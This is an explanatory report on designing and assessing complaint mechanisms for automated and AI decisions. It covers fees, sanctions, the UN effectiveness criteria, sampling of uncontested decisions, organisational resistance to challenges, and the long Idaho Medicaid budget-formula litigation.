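Some people use complaints to silence others. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield studied a sample from more than 108 million requests to remove material for breach of copyright, mostly sent by automated systems. In 4.2% of the sampled requests, the material clearly did not match the work it had supposedly copied. The researchers had clear doubts about the validity of 28.4% of the sample.

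Granting an honest complaint can also hurt someone else. For example, a politician might ask an image generator to block every picture of him, including a cartoonist's satire. Before granting a request that would take something from another person, the reviewer should normally tell that person and consider the reply. If the complaint is about an intimate image, the platform should remove the image first and hear from the person who posted it afterwards.

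The other party usually needs to know what the complaint alleges but not who made it. A woman who reports a violent former partner's post could be in danger if the platform gave him her name.

### Too many complaints

AI has made complaints much easier to write. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used open-source software project curl, described the effect in *Death by a Thousand Slops* (2025). The project paid outsiders for reports of security flaws. By July 2025, about 20% of that year's reports looked like worthless AI output, and only about 5% of all reports had identified a real vulnerability. Several volunteers had to check each report, and the project ended the payments in January 2026.

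The cash reward makes curl an unusual case, since most people who complain about an AI system get nothing for a false report. However, PPC Land reports that in July 2026 the EDPB warned that complaint volumes, driven partly by AI, were also stretching data protection authorities.

A sudden surge in complaints may be legitimate. In March 2026 one non-profit organisation sent Appeals Centre Europe hundreds of disputes about racist posts on Instagram during and after a single football match. By the time of its report, the centre had reviewed 20 of them and agreed with the organisation on all 20. As AI tools improve, more of the complaints they help write will probably be correct, and organisations will need both better filters and more capacity to correct mistakes.

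Organisations can limit the load in four ways, each of which could exclude people with good complaints.

| Measure | What it discourages | Whom it could exclude | Safer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | Casual and mass complaints | People with little money or small losses | Charge only bulk senders, and refund valid complaints |
| Identity check | Complaints in someone else's name | People without documents, or who fear exposure | Check only before disclosing or changing a personal record |
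| Sorting by software | Duplicates and obvious spam | People who write unusually or in a less common language | Let software group and rank complaints, but not reject them |
| Sanctions | Repeated bad faith | Charities, and people whom a system wrongs repeatedly | Warn first, set an end date and allow an appeal |

Fees have the strongest argument in their favour. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) describes a laboratory experiment in which Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec recreated content moderation as a game. Outside review made platforms' decisions more accurate when complainants paid a fee that they got back if they won. But the result depended on this fee arrangement, and the rulings in the game were binding, unlike those of the EU's dispute bodies.

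All eleven EU bodies are now free to users. One charged about €10 until Hungary's regulator abolished the fee in March 2026. Sullivan and colleagues, who work with a group of platforms that have to pay for the disputes, argue that the bodies compete for users by charging nothing and that the system now rewards quantity over quality. User Rights rejected nearly half of its cases as inadmissible, which gives the argument some support. But many of the people who filed those cases may have misunderstood what the body could review.

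Fees also deter people with good cases. After the UK introduced fees of up to £1,200 for employment tribunals in 2013, the number of claims fell by about two-thirds. The share of claims that succeeded did not rise, so the fees had not selectively deterred weak claims. The UK Supreme Court struck down the fees in 2017. Third parties affected by an AI system they never chose have an even better argument against paying to correct it.

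Identity checks make sense when an organisation is about to reveal or change someone's file, but they are harder to justify for a simple report. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities say that platforms should not have to identify people who report illegal content unless strictly necessary. EDPB (2026) notes that some respondents to its consultation welcomed this as protection for people who report.

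Software can safely group similar complaints, but letting it reject them is riskier, because it may misclassify an unfamiliar problem as spam. A person should check at least a sample of the complaints it ranks lowest.

The Digital Services Act provides a reasonable model for sanctions. It requires platforms to suspend the handling of notices from people who frequently submit clearly unfounded ones, but only after a warning and for a reasonable period. An organisation that copies this should count only complaints made in bad faith or plainly without basis. If it counted every unsuccessful complaint, it could ban a charity that files many complaints because it helps many people.

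## Judging whether the mechanism works

A complaints team can answer every message on time even if most of the people its organisation has wronged never write. The team cannot learn about those people from its own files, so someone outside the team should assess the mechanism, such as an internal auditor, a regulator, or a charity with access to the records. A 2020 United Nations report on non-state complaint mechanisms concluded that few were "fulfilling their envisaged role".

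### Start with the UN's eight criteria

Principle 31 of the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights lists eight criteria for an effective complaint mechanism outside the courts. Seven apply to both companies and public bodies, and the eighth applies only to mechanisms that companies help to run. The criteria are general enough to fit a mine or a clothing factory, so an assessor has to work out what to observe for each one.

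| Criterion | What it requires | What to check for an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | People trust the mechanism, and someone answers for its fairness | Whether reviewers report to the team that runs the system |
| Accessible | The intended users know about it and get help with barriers | How many of 50 recently affected people know how to complain |
| Predictable | A known procedure, with time frames and a way to monitor outcomes | Promised and actual dates for each stage, including the correction itself |
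| Equitable | Complainants can get the information and advice they need | Whether complainants in 20 files saw the score, the data and the rule before the ruling |
| Transparent | Complainants hear about progress, and the public about performance | Whether published figures include the number of people affected as well as the number of complaints |
| Rights-compatible | Outcomes accord with human rights | Whether any settlement left a discriminatory rule in use |
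| A source of continuous learning | The organisation learns from complaints | Whether five successful complaints each led to a change in the data, model or rule, or to a recorded reason for making none |
| Based on dialogue | The company consults the people the mechanism is for, and seeks agreed solutions | Which affected groups it consulted, and what it changed as a result |

The UN's commentary on dialogue sets a stricter standard than most companies follow. Under it, a company cannot legitimately "both be the subject of complaints and unilaterally determine their outcome". If the two sides cannot agree and a ruling is needed, an independent third party should therefore make it, so a purely internal appeal would not meet the standard.

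The assessor should also use the channel herself, with a senior manager's permission. For example, she could report a driverless taxi without opening an account and see whether anyone finds the footage. Abiri's "credible second look" can serve as a shorter test for a single complaint, with the added condition that the explanation and remedy make sense in the organisation's publicly declared terms. A UN guidance note, available from Evidensia, suggests good practice for each of the eight criteria.

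An organisation could do well on all eight criteria and still leave most of its mistakes uncorrected, because the criteria don't require it to find out how many it makes.

### Calculate five measures together

| Measure | What it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Take-up rate | Share of wrongly affected people who use the mechanism | It can be high while reviewers reject good complaints |
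| Overturn rate | Share of reviewed complaints in which the organisation changes its output or action | A high rate can come from a bad system or from generous reviewers |
| Time to correction | Time from the harmful act until the organisation puts it right | The average can hide a few very long waits |
| Recurrence | How often a fault returns after a repair, per decision in which it could occur | Reports can fall because people have given up |
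| Group differences | Gaps between groups in the other four measures | Equal overturn rates can hide unequal take-up |

The plain number of complaints is not among them, because a small number may only mean that the channel is hard to find.

A low overturn rate is as ambiguous as a high one because it could come from careful decisions or from reviewers who approve whatever the software did. To find out which, the assessor can have a second reviewer decide a sample of old complaints again without seeing the first ruling. The sample should include both successful and rejected complaints. She should also separate reversals on the merits from wins by default, which made up most of users' wins at one EU dispute body.

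Organisations can make the time to correction look short by leaving out unfinished cases. Suppose staff settled 90 complaints in two days each, and ten others are still open after 100 days. The average is two days for the closed complaints but nearly 12 for all 100, and the second figure will keep rising until staff settle the rest. Organisations should measure from the harmful act, because a tenant who took a month to find the complaint form spent that month without a flat. They should keep measuring until the landlord has the corrected score, which may be well after the company has closed her complaint.

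Managers should use these figures to decide what to investigate, and avoid basing bonuses on any one of them. Reviewers who know their manager wants a low overturn rate can produce one by rejecting more complaints.

### Check decisions that nobody contested

The assessor can estimate how many wronged people never complained by checking a random sample of uncontested decisions.

Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions in a year. People contest 1,000 of them, and reviewers overturn 600. The agency might be proud that only 1% of people complained and most of them won. The assessor then has staff check 500 uncontested decisions, and they find 15 errors.

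| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontested decisions | 100,000 − 1,000 | 99,000 |
| Error rate in the sample | 15 ÷ 500 | 3% |
| Estimated undetected errors | 99,000 × 3% | 2,970 |
| Estimated errors in total | 2,970 + 600 | 3,570 |
| Share of errors the mechanism caught | 600 ÷ 3,570 | 17% |

The mechanism corrected 17% of the errors, missing about five for every one it caught. If the reviewers made no mistakes, the take-up rate (the share of wronged people who used the mechanism) was also 17%. If they wrongly rejected 40 of the other 400 complaints, then 640 wronged people used the mechanism and the take-up rate was 18%, but it still corrected only 17% of the errors.

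A different random sample would probably have contained a few more or fewer errors. With 15 errors in 500 decisions, the usual 95% range for the true error rate is about 1.8% to 4.9%. That means roughly 1,800 to 4,800 undetected errors, so the mechanism caught between 11% and 25% of all errors. Even at 25%, it missed three-quarters of them, so the assessor doesn't need a larger sample to conclude that it is missing most errors. She would need one to tell whether the mechanism had improved since last year. Checking 2,000 decisions and finding the same 3% error rate would narrow the range for the share caught to between 14% and 21%.

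Even if staff had found no errors in 500 decisions, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.6%. At that rate, there would be about 600 undetected errors, as many as the mechanism had corrected.

The estimate also depends on how well staff can recognise an error. They should not know which result the agency would prefer, and they should not rely on the software's score. Even then, staff who read only the file will miss mistakes that only the person affected could point out, such as an advance paid to another woman with the same name. They should therefore phone some of the people in the sample. If each check takes 20 minutes, 500 checks take about 167 hours, or four to five weeks of one employee's time. The agency must also correct the 15 errors and look for others with the same causes.

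Sampling can reveal unequal treatment that doesn't show up in complaint figures. Suppose half of the 100,000 decisions are about people who read English easily, half are about people who don't, and the assessor checks 250 uncontested decisions from each group.

| | Read English easily | Do not |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 800 | 200 |
| Overturned | 480 (60%) | 120 (60%) |
| Errors in the sample | 5 of 250 | 10 of 250 |
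| Estimated undetected errors | 984 | 1,992 |
| Share of errors caught | 33% | 6% |

Reviewers treated both groups' complaints alike, but the mechanism caught about a third of the errors in one group and hardly any in the other. The samples are small, but the plausible ranges, 18% to 53% and 3% to 10%, do not overlap. If a group makes up only 5% of the people affected, a general sample of 500 decisions would include about 25 from that group. That is too few to be useful, so the assessor should sample such a group separately.

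### Look for signs of resistance

An organisation that handles routine complaints well may behave differently when someone challenges the system itself. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 such disputes.

The researchers searched a public database of AI incidents for words such as "protest", "petition" and "lawsuit", which returned 296 results. They added cases from news coverage and from two earlier studies, which covered 40 and 48 cases. Removing duplicates left 87 candidates. They kept disputes in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable organisation, and stopped adding cases when new ones showed nothing different. One researcher coded all the cases and two others each checked half. They disagreed about 12 cases, mostly because the first coder had missed evidence, and settled these by discussion.

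Organisations responded in six ways:

- **Denying responsibility.** Air Canada argued that its chatbot, which had given a customer wrong information about a fare, was a separate legal entity. A tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him.
- **Denying or playing down the harm.** A vice president of the US National Eating Disorders Association accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot. The association accepted that there was a problem after evidence emerged.
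- **Restricting challenges.** Arkansas used an algorithm to set hours of home care. When people sued over cuts, the state argued that they had to finish its internal procedures first, but its Supreme Court disagreed.
- **Defending the algorithm.** In 2020 the UK's prime minister called an algorithm that had set A-level grades "robust", days before the government abandoned its results.
- **Avoiding scrutiny.** Teachers in Houston could not at first examine the software that rated them, because it was proprietary.
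- **Conceding little, or late.** Amazon appealed against a French fine for monitoring warehouse workers and continued the practice in the meantime.

Some of these responses can be justified. A software supplier may have had no part in a decision, and a police officer may have misused an accurate match. The assessor should look for evidence that supports them. If staff closed 30 complaints as another company's responsibility, she can check whether they told the complainants which company it was, and whether that company agreed that it was responsible.

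Five factors affected how the disputes turned out. People did better when they could trace a concrete harm to a particular organisation, and when they had allies and publicity. It also mattered whether the organisation could easily change course, whether anyone could enforce a ruling against it, and whether people presented their case as part of a wider pattern. Strength in one factor did not make up for weakness in another. For example, Google employees organised a visible campaign against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, but the contract prevented the company from withdrawing.

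Four disputes ended within a year, including those over the A-level grades and the eating disorder chatbot. In all four, the harm was immediate, it was clear who had caused it, and the organisation had an easy alternative. A feedback mechanism can provide some of these conditions without a public campaign. Action identifiers let people trace a harm to its source, and rulings become enforceable if the organisation commits to obeying an outside reviewer.

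The study cannot show how often organisations resist complaints. It relies on public sources, which would miss complaints that were resolved quickly or dropped after the first refusal. Pi and colleagues acknowledge that high-profile disputes are over-represented. The six responses are useful as a list of things to look for, but the assessor should not assume that she will find them.

### Idaho's Medicaid budgets

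The longest of the 43 disputes began in 2012. Idaho's Medicaid programme, part of the US public health insurance system for people on low incomes, pays for support that lets adults with developmental disabilities live at home or in the community instead of in an institution. A contractor records each person's needs, and a spreadsheet formula, rather than machine learning, converts them into a yearly budget. For one woman, the formula started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, added $8,881.87 because of her living situation, and then made other adjustments.

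Participants sued after the state reduced some budgets in 2011. The *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) from the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho describes a mechanism that would have failed most of the tests above.

People could once ask an employee to reconsider a budget, and 62% of reconsidered budgets went up. That figure alone does not show whether the formula was bad or the staff were generous. The department then abolished reconsideration, losing both a way to correct errors and its best warning that the formula might be wrong. It estimated that the formula gave too little to 10% to 15% of the programme's roughly 3,600 participants, or 360 to 540 people, but it had never checked the actual number. It could have done so by reviewing a sample of uncontested budgets.

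There were reasons to expect errors. The department started with 3,512 participants' records when it built the formula, but its statistical software could use only 733. The department defended the result by pointing out that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed. The judge replied that "averages do not negate specifics", since a surplus in one person's budget does not pay for another person's care.

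The remaining appeal was hard to use:

- Nearly 39% of participants had no legal guardian or conservator. A service coordinator said that none of her clients could manage an appeal without help. When a lawyer asked how the department made sure that people without a willing helper could appeal, a manager answered, "I'm not aware that we do anything."
- Managers could raise a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it. No law or regulation defined the phrase, and a refusal came without reasons.
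- The department did not allow the scoring booklet into hearings, because its publisher held the copyright. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars, but nobody could prove a scoring mistake without the booklet.
- The hearing officer could send a case back but could not change the budget.

The judge ruled that the unreliable formula and the weak appeal process violated the participants' right to due process. He told the department to plan regular tests of the formula, define its standard, give reasons, and find a committed helper for each person who appealed. In a settlement the court approved in January 2017, the department agreed to replace the formula, aiming to do so within 24 months.

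The department has missed every deadline since. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025), the court set a final date of June 2022, and nearly three years later there was still no replacement. The judge held the department in contempt and ordered it to pay the participants' lawyers for a year of monitoring. But he called the department's defence of substantial compliance "a close call" and credited it with serious efforts. Its main fault was delaying the launch on its own authority because of conditions attached to federal pandemic funding. It could have looked for money to run both systems or asked the court for more time.

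Secrecy caused trouble again when the publisher of the replacement assessment would not let participants see the manual. The court ruled in August 2023 that hiding it would be unconstitutional, according to ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025). The publisher then stopped working with Idaho, and the department had to choose another assessment. A working group that included the participants' own lawyers had reviewed the product without foreseeing the problem. A buyer can avoid this by asking before signing whether the people being scored can read the manual.

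The two sides still disagree about what caused the delay. According to a document in the Idaho Legislature's records (2026), the replacement was on course until the participants' lawyers raised new concerns in late spring 2022. But the court's order dates the argument over the manual to 2021.

Participants have nevertheless gained a good deal. The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit* says that, until the new process is ready, their budgets will stay at the highest level they have received since July 2011. It also says that Medicaid will pay trained helpers for appeals. An assessor should record the effects on individual budgets separately from those on the formula, because the lawsuit might look like a success if judged only by the first and would look like a failure if judged only by the second. Pi and colleagues similarly advise campaigners to treat carrying out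 a ruling as a separate stage that needs its own monitoring.

That stage was unfinished in 2026. The Idaho Council on Developmental Disabilities reported at one point that the state had narrowed its choice to three assessments. Legislators cut payments to some care providers by $21.8 million for the year from July 2026, undoing part of a 2022 increase, according to News From The States. Some legislators said the increase had been meant partly for the new budget tool, which was never introduced.

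### Ask people, but check the records

A survey of complainants costs less than sampling decisions and can measure trust, which matters because people who expect an unfair hearing may not ask for one. Abiri cites the psychologist Tom Tyler, who holds that people accept decisions when they have had a say, the process seems neutral, staff treat them with respect, and they can understand the explanation. Experiments only partly support the idea that automated decisions seem fairer when people have a right to challenge them.

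In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues ran a laboratory study in which an algorithm divided goods among a group. Participants thought the division was fairer when they could adjust it together, but explaining the algorithm's standards did not by itself make it seem fairer. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Mireia Yurrita and colleagues showed 267 people decisions about loans. A chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight did, though a study of this size could miss a small effect. A later review, *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), suggests that merely having a person involved may not be enough to make a decision seem fair.

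Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues got a more discouraging result in *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (2020). They gave people different ways to appeal the removal of social media content, and none made the decision seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy than having no appeal. Many participants objected to the rules, automation or inconsistent treatment, which an appeal about one decision cannot settle.

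The design of the appeal may matter too. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) cites research in which people thought a review was fairer if someone new carried it out. It also describes a study in which users of real platforms complained of unclear instructions, no reply and no access to a person. Participants in an experiment who only read that they could appeal would not encounter these problems.

People's ratings also depend on whether they get the outcome they want. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) reports an experiment in which participants were randomly told that an algorithm had passed or failed them. Those who failed rated the process about one point less fair on a seven-point scale than those who passed, although the process was otherwise the same.

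An organisation could improve its survey results by granting more complaints. Suppose people who win their complaints rate the process at five and people who lose rate it at four. If the share of winners rises from 20% to 80%, the average rises from 4.2 to 4.8, even if staff treat everyone as before and half of the extra wins are undeserved. Comparing only the losers' ratings from year to year removes most of this effect.

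A rating also doesn't show whether anyone corrected the error. A tenant may be grateful for a prompt, courteous letter without knowing that her screening report still lists another woman's eviction, while another may resent a careful review that rightly upheld the refusal. The assessor should therefore also ask respondents what changed and when, and compare their answers with the file. She should ask similar questions of people who never complained, since a survey of complainants leaves out those who could not find the form.
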